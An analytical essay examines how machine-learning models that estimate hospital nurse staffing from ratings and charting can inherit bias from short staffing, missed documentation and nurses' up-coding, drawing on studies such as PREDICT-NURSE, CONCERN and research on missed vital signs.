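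An error that all the raters share does not average out. If every shift leader in the hospital rates two patients in 20 at level 0 when they need level 1b care, a model that reproduces the ratings perfectly will have a test error of zero but give every 20-patient ward 1.5 posts too few. A model would also reproduce exaggerated ratings. Meredith raises the possibility that nurses rated some patients too high to get more staff, and the model learned from those ratings.

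A model trained on nurses' ratings would partly correct an error that varies with staffing. Suppose nurses rate accurately on well-staffed shifts but 0.1 WTE per patient too low on short-staffed ones, and half of all shifts are short-staffed. On a short-staffed shift, the nurses' figure for 20 patients is 2 WTE too low. The model's inputs do not include the number of nurses on duty, so it learns the average and is 1 WTE too low on every shift. This helps a short-staffed ward, because the estimate no longer drops on those shifts. But the average error, which matters more for how many people the hospital employs, stays the same.

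The model can also reproduce rating habits peculiar to one ward, even though the ward's identity is not an input. The share of men was among the inputs that contributed most, and Meredith suggests this may reflect single-sex gynaecology and urology wards. If nurses on a gynaecology ward underrated how much nursing their patients needed, the model could learn to give wards with few men lower estimates.

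### Two ways for a shortage to affect the estimate

A staff shortage can distort a model's estimates through the charts it reads or the nurses' ratings it was trained on. If busy nurses chart less today, today's estimate falls. The hospital could measure this effect by completing the charts afterwards and running the model again. If the ratings used for training were too low, the model's weights are wrong, and its estimate will be too low even when today's charts are complete and accurate.

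The label is the main risk for Meredith's model because most of its inputs are administrative, with a few exceptions. Delirium or a pressure ulcer enters the data only if someone notices and records it, and patients may stay longer if nobody has time to prepare them for discharge.

Such inputs hardly change during a patient's stay. The model has the early warning score from admission but none of the later ones, so it cannot detect when a patient deteriorates on the third day or has recovered and is waiting to leave. Meredith notes that these two gaps cause errors in opposite directions and that their net effect is hard to determine.

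Running the model live could also make it depend more on nurses' charting. Hospitals often code diagnoses long after admission, but Meredith suggests that the information may already be in the electronic clinical history or in nursing and medical handover notes. If the software took diagnoses from the handover notes, the estimate would fall when a nurse had no time to write a full handover.

A Brazilian model could be distorted in both ways. Da Rosa, Vaz and Lucena (2024), in *Nursing workload*, used 43,871 ratings that nurses at a university hospital in Porto Alegre had made with the Perroca instrument, and called these ratings the gold standard. The inputs came from the electronic record and included 846 kinds of nursing care, 189 nursing diagnoses, medicines, diets and vital signs. The model was a *random forest*, which combines the results of many decision trees, in this case 1,000.

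The model put 72% of patients in the same one of Perroca's four classes as the nurses did. Nurses had put 51% of patients in the semi-intensive class, so always choosing that class would have matched their ratings about half the time. The model agreed with the nurses on 93% of the patients they had placed in the intermediate class, but only 46% of those in the intensive class. Meredith observes that mistakes about individual patients may matter little in a ward's total, but the Brazilian study has no method for turning the classes into staff numbers.

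Nursing care was the most important type of input to the model overall. Nurses at this hospital prescribe this care based on their own diagnoses, so a bed bath in the plan, like a doctor's order, can stay in the record even if nobody had time to give it. But a hurried nurse might write a shorter plan and also give the patient a lower rating. The inputs and the label would then both understate the patient's need, and the model's estimates would still match the nurses' ratings.

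Da Rosa and colleagues also excluded patients who had been in hospital for less than 48 hours, because they expected too few of the inputs to apply that early in a stay. New patients can need a lot of nursing, which is why the SNCT has higher multipliers for admission units. A model that needs two days of records would be difficult to use on a ward with many new patients.

### A national programme that starts by copying the tool

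The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a British public funder, is paying for PREDICT-NURSE, the largest project of this kind. Saville, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) explain in *Predicting Nurse Staffing Requirements From Routinely Collected Data (PREDICT-NURSE) protocol* that nurse staffing requirements have no gold standard, so they will first reproduce SNCT assessments. The protocol called for at least five hospital trusts. HDR UK's *PREDICT-NURSE (Predicting Nurse Staffing Requirements from Routinely Collected Data)*, a register entry approved in February 2026, lists eight hospitals.

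The researchers plan to use much more detailed inputs than Meredith had. Where hospitals can supply them, these will include drips, oxygen, one-to-one supervision, observations, and assessments of how to move patients safely. Data on operations and anaesthetics may help with surgical wards, where the earlier model did badly. But many of these records depend on nurses' charting, so a shortage of nurses could affect the new models through their inputs as well.

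The size of this effect will depend partly on how the researchers treat gaps in the records. According to the protocol, when a care activity is not recorded every day, they must decide "whether to assume it is still needed or not". For example, a patient's chart might show two-hourly turning on Monday and nothing on Tuesday. If the software treats the gap as no need, the estimate falls whenever nurses are too busy to chart. If it carries Monday's entry forward, the estimate does not fall for that reason, but a patient who can now turn over unaided still counts as needing help. The researchers could calculate the estimate both ways and check whether the results differ more on short-staffed days.

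Earlier studies found that better-staffed wards tend to file more incident reports, possibly because their nurses have more time, so Saville and colleagues will not use these reports to measure harm. Care documentation may have the same problem.

After copying the SNCT, the researchers will test whether patients do worse and nurses report more problems when staffing falls below the new estimates. They will also compare the results with those for the SNCT. A related University of Southampton project, *PREDICT-NURSE validation and extension*, will use existing data to make a similar comparison and will check the algorithm in a second hospital.

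If much of the variation in nurses' ratings is chance, a model that evens it out may do better than the ratings in these tests, identifying the truly short-staffed shifts more accurately. That would be a good argument for automation. As with the SNCT evaluation, though, the tests would not reveal an error that was the same size on every ward.

The project's data could also be used to test the label directly. The researchers could use the number of patients per nurse to separate well-staffed shifts from short-staffed ones, fit a model to the ratings from each group, and apply both models to the same patients. If the model trained on short-staffed shifts gave lower estimates, this would probably be because nurses rate patients lower when short-staffed. However, managers may send extra nurses to wards whose patients are sicker in ways the data do not show, which would produce a similar gap.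 The test would also miss any error that nurses make equally on both kinds of shift.

### Models trained on recorded care

Other recent models learn from the care that nurses recorded instead of from ratings. *Development of a Data-Based Method for Predicting Nursing Workload* (2025) used records of 11.2 million nursing activities from eight wards of the University Hospital Zürich. Each activity has a standard duration, which nurses can usually change. The model was trained to predict, three days ahead, the total number of minutes recorded on a ward in one shift.

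Its average error was 259 minutes, compared with 345 minutes for assuming that the workload would stay the same. It predicted only 24.5% of the increases of six hours or more. The most important inputs were past averages for the type of shift and for the ward, so a ward that recorded too little workload last year would get a low forecast this year. The researchers acknowledge that some care goes unrecorded because of high workload and lack of time, and that their models are "predicting recorded workload rather than the actual required workload".

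They also warn that staffing a hospital by the forecasts could create a feedback loop. One remedy they suggest is to update the model regularly with new data, but in the ward model described earlier, updating on new records is what drives staffing down. Another is to divide the recorded workload by the number of nurses. On a short-staffed ward the recorded care is *c* × *u* × *S*, so dividing by *S* leaves *c* × *u*, which reflects nurses' recording habits rather than what patients need. A third suggestion, predicting the workload under different staffing levels, is more promising but requires data from some shifts that had enough nurses.

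A Chinese model shows that good inputs do not make up for a poor label. Ren, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Machine Learning–Based Patient Classification System for a Gastroenterology Ward*, sorted patients using inputs that describe their condition: self-care ability, severity of illness, whether they were critically ill and the level of any surgery. For the label, they counted the nursing activities in each patient's record for the day and multiplied the counts by average durations, which observers had measured with stopwatches.

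On days away from surgery, the model correctly classified 94.4% of cases as above or below a two-hour threshold, but more than 80% of cases were below it anyway. The final system allows 57 minutes of nursing a day for a patient who depends heavily on others but is only moderately ill. This may well match the records, but it is hard to believe it covers all the care such a patient needs, unless someone other than a nurse does the washing and feeding.

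When observers timed the care of another 357 patients, 89% of the times fell within the predicted range. Ren and colleagues say their original data may have missed care that nurses gave but did not document. Timing could correct for that, but it cannot measure care that patients needed and did not receive.

Some models use labels that reflect nursing work less directly. *Identifying Key Predictors of Nursing Workload in Emergency Infusion Rooms* measures workload by daily treatment chair use. *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* estimates demand by adding up intensive care patients' risks of deterioration. The table shows what each label can leave out.

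| Model | Label | Need that the label can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Meredith | Staffing calculated from nurses' SNCT levels | Needs that nurses in general underrate |
| Da Rosa and colleagues | Nurses' Perroca class | Needs that nurses in general underrate |
| *Development of a Data-Based Method for Predicting Nursing Workload* | Recorded minutes of care | Care not given or not recorded |
| Ren and colleagues | Recorded activities multiplied by timed durations | Care not given or not recorded |
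| *Identifying Key Predictors of Nursing Workload in Emergency Infusion Rooms* | Daily use of chairs | Extra work for patients who need more help |
| *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* | Deterioration | Care of stable but dependent patients |

### Language models that read nursing notes

Large language models can read the free text that most of these models ignore, but researchers have mostly tried them on other nursing tasks. The review *An Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models in Clinical Nursing* groups its studies under documentation, decision support, patient communication, education and quality management, with no separate group for estimating staffing needs.

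The closest example in use comes from The US Oncology Network, a group of American cancer practices. Oncology Nursing News describes a patient acuity model there that used data from language-processing software to guide staffing. Nurses at nine sites had scored infusion visits from 1 to 6, and the software extracted their scores from the record, so nurses still judged how much work a patient would be.

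In German nursing homes, researchers gave nurses' notes to a language model that had received no additional training and compared its suggestions with experts' ratings. *Prototyping and evaluation of a clinical decision support system in long-term care* reports good agreement on what staff routinely write down, such as whether a resident stays in their own room. Agreement was worse for dementia and epilepsy, which the notes often did not mention explicitly. The system was intended to help plan residents' care, not to set staffing.

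Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Identification of Nursing Diagnoses and Interventions From Nursing Records*, used a language model to match free-text records to a standard list of nursing diagnoses and interventions. Such software could supply tidier inputs to a staffing model. But it treats what the nurse wrote as the correct answer, so even a perfect system would recover only the care that was recorded.

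Healthcare Dive reports that a language model that read pairs of patient histories from emergency departments picked the patient with the higher acuity, meaning the more urgent need for attention, 89% of the time. Choosing between two patients does not show how many hours of nursing either one needs.

The strongest evidence that nursing records contain useful signals comes from CONCERN, an early warning system that predicts deterioration from the content and metadata of nurses' documentation. Liu, in *Machine learning unlocks a treasure trove of insights from nursing documentation*, reports 36% lower mortality and 11% shorter stays with the system. CONCERN predicts what happens to the patient rather than a nurse's rating. Its inputs could still be misleading if nurses on a short-staffed ward are worried about a patient but have no time to write anything.

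A language model used without extra training, like the one in the German study, isn't trained on a hospital's staffing labels, so it can't learn past shortages from them. But the hospital would still have to convert "needs help with washing" into minutes of nursing time. If it based those minutes on its own past records or staffing, the estimates would still reflect the old shortage.

The notes may also contain too little detail for a language model to tell a patient who needed an hour of help from one who needed three. In *Analysis of nursing notes and mapping of nursing surveillance activities*, a study of gallbladder surgery patients in Korea, most notes consisted of similar standard statements, with very little free text about the individual patient. The study also cites earlier evidence that nurses document fewer interventions than they believe they carry out.

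## What happens to the record when a ward is short of nurses

If nurses chart less when their ward is short-staffed, the effect should be easiest to measure in vital signs. Every patient must have them taken, a protocol sets when each set is due, and many hospitals record them on devices that log the time. Redfern, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) used such records in *The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs*, the first study to compare staffing with missed care without relying on anyone's memory of what was missed.

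### Vital signs on 32 wards

The study covered 32 medical and surgical wards of one large English hospital from April 2012 to March 2015 and included nearly 2.9 million complete sets of vital signs. Each set gives a National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which rises as the patient's vital signs become more abnormal, and the score determines when the next set is due. At this hospital, a score of 0 meant the next set was due in 12 hours, and a score of 2 meant it was due in 6.

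The researchers counted an observation as missed if it was overdue by more than 67% of the interval. If an observation was due in an hour, they counted it as missed when more than 100 minutes had passed. They then compared each ward's missed observations for the day with the nursing hours on its roster.

Nurses missed 17.1% of observations overall, and 44% of those due after a high-risk score (above 5). The rate of missed observations was 1.7% lower for each extra hour of registered nursing per patient day (rate ratio 0.983, 95% confidence interval 0.979 to 0.987) and 4.6% lower for each extra hour of assistants' time (0.954, 0.949 to 0.958). Dividing the average rates by these ratios gives the rates expected with one hour less.

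| Observations | Missed on average | With one registered nurse hour less per patient | With one assistant hour less per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17.1% | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| After a high-risk score | 44% | 44.8% | 44% |

Short staffing thins the record of vital signs, but only very slightly. The wards averaged 4.75 registered nurse hours per patient day, so losing one hour would cut staffing by about a fifth, slightly more than the typical variation from day to day. On a ward with 100 observations due each day, nurses would then miss only about one more every three days, and the share of observations they did not miss would fall by about 0.4%. In the ward model described earlier, a ward that loses a fifth of its staff also loses a fifth of its recorded care.

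The true effect may be larger. If managers put more nurses on busy days, the extra work hides some of the benefit of the extra staff, and the researchers could adjust only for admissions and the share of observations on sicker patients. The ratios also average over well-staffed and badly staffed days. When the researchers split the days into low, medium and high staffing, going from low to medium numbers of assistants reduced missed observations substantially. Going from medium to high helped only when there were few registered nurses, and then only a little. A badly short-staffed ward may therefore lose more of its record than the table suggests.

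Some of the missing observations were probably unnecessary. The protocol's intervals rest on expert opinion, and Redfern and colleagues think nurses' clinical judgement explains most departures from it. Nurses at the same hospital were reluctant to wake sleeping patients, and some patients were away having scans or operations. If a nurse skips a check because the patient doesn't need it, a tool that counts observations should count one fewer.

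### The largest gaps are around the sickest patients

The 44% after a high-risk score partly reflects how the study defines a missed observation. An observation due in 12 hours counts as missed only once it is 8 hours late, but one due in an hour counts as missed once it is 40 minutes late. Sicker patients still have more observations, because theirs are due more often. But a tool that counts completed observations captures a smaller share of their scheduled monitoring than of healthier patients'.

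Missed observations depended far more on how sick the patients were than on how many nurses were on duty. The rate ratio for the share of observations on patients with a score of 3 or more was 4.83, apparently for a change in that share from 0% to 100%. On that reading, a rise of ten percentage points in the share would take missed observations from 17.1% to about 20%, roughly ten times the effect of losing a registered nurse hour. So the record is missing the largest share of scheduled observations on days when patients are sicker and need more nursing.

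The share of observations missed also varied greatly by ward. Nurses missed 5.5% in surgical high care and 45.2% in neurological rehabilitation, where many patients may have been stable enough for nurses to see little point in frequent checks. A hospital that compared wards by their recorded observations would partly be comparing the nurses' habits.

Software could avoid much of this by counting the observations the protocol schedules instead of the ones nurses complete. However, the schedule depends on the last recorded score. If a patient with a score of 0 deteriorates and the next set of observations is late, the software keeps scheduling 12-hourly checks until someone takes them.

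Tired staff may also fall behind, even if there are enough of them. In *Nurses' 12-hour shifts and missed or delayed vital signs observations*, Dall'Ora, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) studied high-risk patients on the same hospital's wards over the same period. They counted an observation as delayed if it was overdue by a third of the interval, which happened 53% of the time. Delays were 5% more common when a higher proportion of assistants' hours came from shifts of 12 hours or more (rate ratio 1.05, 95% confidence interval just above 1.00 to 1.10). They report this as the increase for each additional 1% of hours, but the ratio makes more sense for a change from none of those hours to all of them, which would raise delays from about 53% to 56%.

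Dall'Ora and colleagues found no significant effect of registered nurses' long shifts, and no significant effect of any staff group's long shifts on missed observations. The result for assistants' long shifts is only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence. If it is real, two wards with the same hours per patient day can produce different records because assistants work longer shifts on one of them.

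### The care and charting that nurses drop first

Vital signs may be a poor guide to the rest of the record, because nurses say they skip measuring them less often than most other care. *The association between nurse staffing and omissions in nursing care* (Griffiths, Recio-Saucedo and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 18 studies that had asked nurses, or in two cases patients, what care was missed. In the studies that used the most common European questionnaire, which has 13 items, nurses most often missed comforting and talking with patients, followed by teaching patients and families, and then adequately documenting nursing care. With an American questionnaire of 24 items, helping patients to walk was missed most often and vital signs second least often.

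More recent surveys show a similar order. In *Prevalence and Predictors of Missed Nursing Care in Greek Public Hospitals*, nurses rated how often care was missed from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Turning patients every two hours scored 3.48, emotional support 2.57 and vital signs 1.55. In *A Global Overview of Missed Nursing Care During Care of In-Patients*, a review of cancer wards, seven sources listed documentation as commonly missed and one listed vital signs.

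Portuguese emergency nurses answered the same 13 questions in 2018 and 2022 for *Nursing Practice Environments and Professional and Care-Related Outcomes in Portuguese Emergency Services*. In 2018 they reported leaving an average of 5.4 kinds of care undone on their most recent shift, and in 2022 the average was 5.9. Documentation and care plans were among the tasks most often left undone in both years.

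These surveys cover care that nurses thought necessary, so their results can differ from those of a comparison with a protocol. A nurse who lets a stable patient sleep through the two o'clock check would probably not report the check as missed, but Redfern and colleagues might have counted it.

Fourteen of the 18 studies in the review found that nurses reported significantly more missed care when there were fewer nurses. One of the largest effects came from England, where the odds of missing any care were 66% lower for nurses with about 6 patients or fewer than for nurses with about 12 or more. Griffiths and colleagues calculate that this is a drop from 89% to 75% in the share of nurses who missed something. Since most nurses still missed some care with half as many patients, most missed care must have other causes as well.

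Nurses' memories are also a weak basis for measuring the effect of a shortage, since someone who felt rushed may recall more missed care. *Patient‐Count and Perceived Workload Associations With Missed Nursing Care* collected reports on 502 shifts at six Italian hospitals. Of seven measures of workload, including the number of patients assigned to the nurse, only the nurse's own sense of the pace and quantity of work had a noticeable independent link with missed care. That link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several measures.

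Only one study in the 2018 review reports a result on charting and nurse numbers. In that survey of 780 nurses at five Kuwaiti hospitals, nurses reported more adequate documentation on units with more registered nurses. The correlations in the study were weak, and the strongest, for teaching patients and families, was −0.12.

If charting does suffer when a ward is short of nurses, staffing falls faster. In the ward model, nurses always left 2% of their care unrecorded, and staffing fell from 7 hours per patient day to 5.7 after ten rounds. If the unrecorded share is instead 2% when the ward is one hour short, 4% when it is two hours short, and so on, staffing falls to 4.8 hours after ten rounds, because each cut makes the next record less complete.

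Late charting matters less than missing charting, except when software calculates a score at a fixed time. *Man vs machine in emergency medicine* (Skyttberg, Chen and Koch, 2018) examined 200 vital sign measurements in emergency care. Documentation took 7.7 minutes when staff charted by hand and 0.6 minutes with automatic recording. Completeness was 95% with manual charting and 98% with automatic recording.

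A delay of eight minutes would seldom change a score that software calculates once a shift. But the study compares two ways of charting, not busy and quiet shifts, and it covers only vital signs. Nurses can put off a written note or a care plan until the end of the shift or later, and no device can record for them the half hour they spent calming a patient.

### What a shortage would do to a score

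No published study appears to have measured how much a need score changes when a ward is short of nurses but its patients' needs stay the same. *Motif discovery in hospital ward vital signs observation networks* found 19 studies of vital sign records and cites six in connection with staffing levels or shift length. These six examine whether staff recorded observations fully and on time, so they measure one input to a need score, not the score.

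A conference abstract, *Are general wards sufficiently staffed to care for level 1 patients?*, is slightly more relevant. It covers 1,402 patients on 22 wards and reports no correlation between a ward's staffing and how many of its patients met criteria for being acutely unwell. The abstract gives the figure as 0.34, but it also describes 0.55 as no correlation. A correlation of 0.55 across 22 wards would be a clear relationship, so the numbers may be something else, such as p-values. Even a reliable correlation would be hard to interpret, because nurses on better-staffed wards might record more of their patients' problems, or managers might have given more nurses to the wards with sicker patients.

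The rules of a scoring tool at least show what could happen. The Nursing Activities Score, used in intensive care, gives points for care that nurses carry out, and 100 points represent one nurse's full time. *Nursing workload and severity of COVID-19 patients in the Intensive Care Unit* lists the points:

- Turning or moving a patient up to three times in 24 hours earns 5.5 points. Doing it more often, or with two nurses, earns 12.4.
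- Staying at the bedside to observe a patient for at least two hours in a shift earns 12.1 points. Four hours or more earns 19.6.

Suppose a patient needs four turns a day, each by one nurse, and four hours of continuous observation. A well-staffed unit provides both and records 32 points. A short-staffed unit provides three turns and two hours of observation, and records 17.6. The second score is 14.4 points lower, or about a seventh of one nurse's time, even though the patient needs the same care.

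Because the score is set in bands, the error does not grow steadily as patients miss more care. A patient who needs eight turns and gets five still scores 12.4 points, because the score changes only when the number of turns falls to three. A moderate shortage could leave most patients' scores unchanged and lower a few sharply. Detecting the effect in real data would therefore require many patients, including some close to the boundaries between bands.

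Tools don't count much of the care that nurses drop first, so omitting it cannot lower a score. Fugulin, one of the Brazilian tools, has no item for emotional support, so a nurse who stops talking to frightened patients doesn't change their ratings. The estimate for those patients was already too low before the shortage. Many tools do count turning, washing and help with walking, which nurses also often miss. If a shortage lowers scores computed from charting, researchers should expect to find most of the effect in these items.

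### When the amount of charting is a signal

So far, a missing entry has meant missing information about a patient's needs. But staff measure more often when they are worried, so how often they measure is also informative.

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) compared how well the results and the timing of laboratory tests predict survival. It used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and covered 272 tests. For each test, one set of models used the result to predict whether a patient would be alive three years later. Another used only the timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and how long it had been since the last such test. For 174 of the 210 tests with enough repeat measurements, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result in 118 of those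 174.

Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at four in the morning, 85.4% survived three years. Among patients tested at four in the afternoon, 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one survived that long. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who seem well, so the hour of the test is a better guide to the first group's survival than the normal result.

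The same holds for nurses' observations. Agniel and colleagues cite earlier research in which hospital patients were more likely to have a cardiac arrest if their nurses recorded vital signs more often. Presumably the nurses checked these patients more often because they had noticed something wrong, and the extra checks didn't cause the arrests.

Sicker patients also have more data in their records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, looked at 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in class 4 on the anaesthetists' illness scale had five times as many days with laboratory results as patients in class 1, the healthiest, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders.

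This helps tools that count charting, because a patient who worries the nurses gets more entries and so more points, even if the software has no rule about worry. But frequent charting can also be routine. Noë, Bullock and colleagues (2022) found in *Temporal patterns in vital sign recording within and across general hospital wards* that the type of ward helped predict when nurses on eight wards recorded vital signs. A set taken at three in the morning may reflect alarm on one ward and normal practice on another.

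### Extra checks as a measure of worry

CONCERN, the early warning system mentioned above, is the most developed use of this signal. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes its inputs, which include how often nurses record vital signs and add comments to them, how often they write notes, what the notes contain, which as-needed medicines they give and which medicines they withhold. The software combines the last 12 hours of this data into a score, using weights fitted to outcomes such as cardiac arrest, sepsis, unplanned transfer to intensive care and death.

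Staff see the result as a colour. The developers set the thresholds from historical data so that 2% to 3% of patients would be red and 20% to 25% yellow, meaning at increased risk but not yet visibly deteriorating. In earlier tests on past records, CONCERN performed about as well as a standard score based on the vital signs themselves and gave its warning 42 hours sooner.

For the trial, the researchers planned to randomise 86 wards at four hospitals in New York and Massachusetts. Doctors and nurses on intervention wards would see the colour in their patient list, while on control wards the software would run without showing it. Randomising whole wards avoided having one nurse care for patients both with and without a visible score.

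The trial ran for a year and included more than 60,000 patients, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Besides having lower mortality, patients monitored by CONCERN had a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis and were about 25% more likely to be transferred to intensive care. The increase in transfers suggests that staff acted on the warnings.

The signal relies on nurses having time for extra checks. Suppose a patient is due for observations every four hours, but an uneasy nurse checks every two. The record then has six sets of observations in 12 hours instead of three. On a short-staffed shift the same nurse, just as uneasy, might manage four sets, which the software would score as mild worry. If the nurse manages only the three scheduled sets, that part of the record is the same as it would be for a patient nobody is worried about.

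Extra checks are probably easier to drop than scheduled ones, since no protocol requires them and no one will ask why they are missing. The study of 32 wards measured only scheduled observations, so the small effect it found is weak evidence about extra checks. Some of CONCERN's other inputs should be less affected by short staffing. For example, a nurse who withholds a blood pressure tablet because the patient's pressure is low has to record the decision however busy the ward is. Columbia's summary does not separate results for well-staffed and short-staffed shifts, so it is unclear whether the warnings get less reliable when there are fewer nurses.

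Developers could add the number of patients per nurse to the inputs of a system like CONCERN. Because CONCERN is trained on what happened to patients, it could then learn that four sets of vital signs on a short-staffed shift are as worrying as six on a normal one. A staffing model trained on recorded care couldn't learn this, because its training data doesn't include those outcomes.

### Whether strained nurses rate patients as needier

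Ratings by nurses could go the other way. A nurse at the end of an exhausting shift may remember the patients as more demanding than they were and rate them higher, without trying to get more staff. This could happen in staffing reviews in England and Wales, where ward nurses assess workload in retrospect, as *Understanding Socio-Material Relations in Nurse Staffing Systems* describes, and so already know how hard the shift was.

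There is little evidence that nurses overrate patients' needs when a ward is short-staffed. *Nurse-perceived workload, staffing, and patient turnover* notes that individual factors may influence nurses' reports of their own workload. But workload, unlike a patient's need, depends partly on how many colleagues are on duty, so a nurse could reasonably report a terrible shift and still rate every patient accurately. Some higher ratings would also be correct, since neglect can make patients worse.

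Both kinds of error could occur on the same shift and nearly cancel out in the ward's total. On the 20-patient ward from the SNCT example, suppose a tired nurse rates one level 0 patient as 1b, which adds 3.2 nursing hours a day with the 2013 multipliers. The same nurse has no time to notice that two other patients have become unstable and rates them 0 instead of 1a, which removes 3.5 hours. The total is then only 0.3 hours too low. A study that compared only ward totals on good and bad days would find no bias, although three patients have the wrong level and the two unstable ones may be in danger.

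Researchers could isolate the effect of strain on nurses' ratings by asking the same nurses to rate similar written cases after well-staffed and short-staffed shifts. The patient in a written case has no hidden symptoms and does not get worse from neglect, so if ratings were higher after short-staffed shifts, the likely cause would be the nurse's state of mind.

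## What happens to the record when it brings staff or money

Where the record brings staff or money, a nurse may also deliberately rate patients as needier than they are because the ward needs help. This is called *up-coding*. Meredith mentions it as a possible reason why 59.3% of ratings on one English hospital's general and high-care wards were at level 1b (stable patients who depend on nurses) and only 17.0% were at level 0. The concern dates back to at least 2009, when Hurst published *Gaming and up-coding*, which Meredith cites.

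### What four patients are worth

Suppose a ward has 20 patients, of whom seven belong at level 0, four at 1a, eight at 1b and one at level 2. With the 2013 multipliers, it needs 28.2 posts. If the nurse in charge records four of the level 0 patients as 1b, the requirement rises by 4 × 0.73, or 2.92 posts, to 31.1. The increase equals 12.8 nursing hours a day, or about one extra person on one 12-hour shift. The ward's counts now match those of the 20-patient ward based on South Tees, so nobody could tell from the counts which of the two had exaggerated.

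When scores determine staffing, it is tempting to score a patient at level 1b. Scoring the patient at level 2 instead would add only 0.25 of a post, and a manager can easily check a claim of organ failure against vital signs and treatment. The choice between levels 0 and 1b is harder to check, and the patient may have gone home before anyone questions it.

But a large share of ratings at level 1b doesn't prove that nurses exaggerate. Meredith points out that dependent patients may stay longer, so nurses rate them more often. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients admitted are dependent and stay nine days, while the other 60 stay four. The dependent patients account for 360 of the 600 patient-days, so 60% of honest daily ratings would be at level 1b. Stays in Meredith's data varied enough to make this realistic, with the middle half lasting from 2 to 10.5 days.

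The hospital's admission units offer a rough comparison because patients soon move on, so long stays affect the figures less. Nurses there placed 36.5% of patients at level 1b. Moving a patient from level 0 to 1b was worth 0.81 of a post, slightly more than on other wards, so nurses who were rating patients up to get staff had at least as much reason to do it there. The lower share fits the explanation based on length of stay, but it is weak evidence because new arrivals are more often acutely ill and belong at level 1a.

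### Second opinions

A better check is to have someone with no stake in the ward's staffing rate the same patients. Saville, Dall'Ora and Griffiths (2020) report one such check, from pilot work at one trust, in *The association between 12-hour shifts and nurses-in-charge's perceptions of missed care*. An expert and 15 trained shift leaders independently rated 847 patients on 14 wards over 81 shifts. They agreed on 89% of patients, with a kappa of 0.71, and the staffing estimates for a shift differed by an average of 1.9%.

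A nurse who routinely moved four patients in 20 to another level could have agreed with an accurate expert on at most 80% of patients. Saville and colleagues give the difference between the nurses' ratings and the expert's as plus or minus 1.9%, so the nurses' ratings may have been higher or lower. On a 31-post ward, 1.9% is 0.6 of a post, less than the effect of moving one patient from level 0 to 1b. Even if the nurses' ratings were higher, the inflation was small.

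The pilot also makes the crowding at level 1b look less suspicious. Agreement was 89% and kappa was 0.71. If kappa was calculated in the usual way, chance agreement was about 62%, which is possible only if the expert put roughly 60% or more of the patients at a single level. Saville and colleagues don't name the level, but the expert had nothing to gain and still produced a distribution about as lopsided as the one in Meredith's data.

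These nurses had just been trained, and they presumably knew that an expert was rating the same patients. On an ordinary difficult night, when a rating might bring extra staff, nurses may be less careful or rate need higher. The pilot therefore shows that trained nurses can rate accurately, but it is weaker evidence that they do so when the rating could affect their staffing.

There is little other evidence on the SNCT's reliability. Griffiths (2020), the full report on the four-hospital study, found an earlier account reporting a reliability of 0.99. That statistic measures internal consistency, not agreement between raters, and it may have come from 30 students observing a single patient.

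Saville and colleagues report that in the four hospitals, shift leaders' ratings covered on average one patient fewer than the administrative records. Leaving out even a level 0 patient lowers a ward's calculated staffing by 0.99 of a post, which is more than the ward would gain by rating another patient 1b instead of 0. Nurses trying to get more staff would be unlikely to leave patients out, so haste seems to be at least as common a source of error as exaggeration.

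Some hospitals already collect better evidence by having external validators check wards' workload data, as three of the six English and Welsh organisations in *Understanding Socio-Material Relations in Nurse Staffing Systems* did. If the validators logged each rating they changed, whether they raised or lowered it, and how many staff were on duty, a hospital could see whether ratings tended to be too high, especially on short-staffed wards.

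### When the reward changes

Declaring that a level 1b patient needs constant one-to-one supervision raises the staffing requirement from about 7.6 hours a day to 24, a far bigger increase than any move between the ordinary levels brings. Griffiths explains that the four hospitals recorded such patients in different ways. One used requests for staff to supervise a patient, so a patient whose ward never asked did not appear as needing supervision. A ward that has given up asking would look as if it had no such patients. Exaggerating the need is harder to keep up, because whoever comes to sit with the patient can see whether the supervision was necessary.

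The number of posts a ward gains in the SNCT by moving one patient up a level has also changed over time. The table shows these gains, using the multipliers Griffiths gives for the tool and its predecessor, which the Association of UK University Hospitals (AUKUH) launched in 2007.

| Version | Level 0 to 1a | Level 0 to 1b | Level 1b to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUKUH, original weights | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.20 |
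| AUKUH, revised weights | 0.91 | 1.07 | 0.58 |
| SNCT, general wards (2012) | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| SNCT, admission units (2013) | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.18 |

When the SNCT weights replaced the revised AUKUH ones, the gain from rating an ordinary patient as acutely ill (level 1a) fell by more than half. If nurses had been responding to that gain, the share of patients rated 1a should have dropped on wards that adopted the new weights, even though the patients themselves had not suddenly changed. A trust that kept its old ratings could look for this drop. It would have to allow for the fact that the tool's developers extensively revised the examples accompanying the level descriptions at the same time. The descriptions stayed largely the same, but the new examples could also have moved patients between levels.

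When the rules haven't changed, a rise in scores is hard to interpret. *Patient Safety and Quality*, a handbook for nurses, describes a Swedish hospital where average scores rose in all four acuity categories between 1995 and 1996. The investigators concluded that patients were sicker and their treatment took longer. The hospital also consistently had fewer staff than the system called for, so nurses had a reason to score high. If they had moved borderline patients up a category, the average would have fallen in both categories, because the lower one would have lost its highest scores and the upper one would have gained new low ones. The rise in all four makes this an unlikely explanation, but nurses could have scored every patient a little higher.

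### Diagnoses that raise an insurer's income

Payment systems provide better tests, because the reward is large and often differs between similar patients. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays for each service in most traditional care. It pays private Medicare Advantage plans a set amount per member that rises with the diagnoses in the member's record. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) found that members of private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare.

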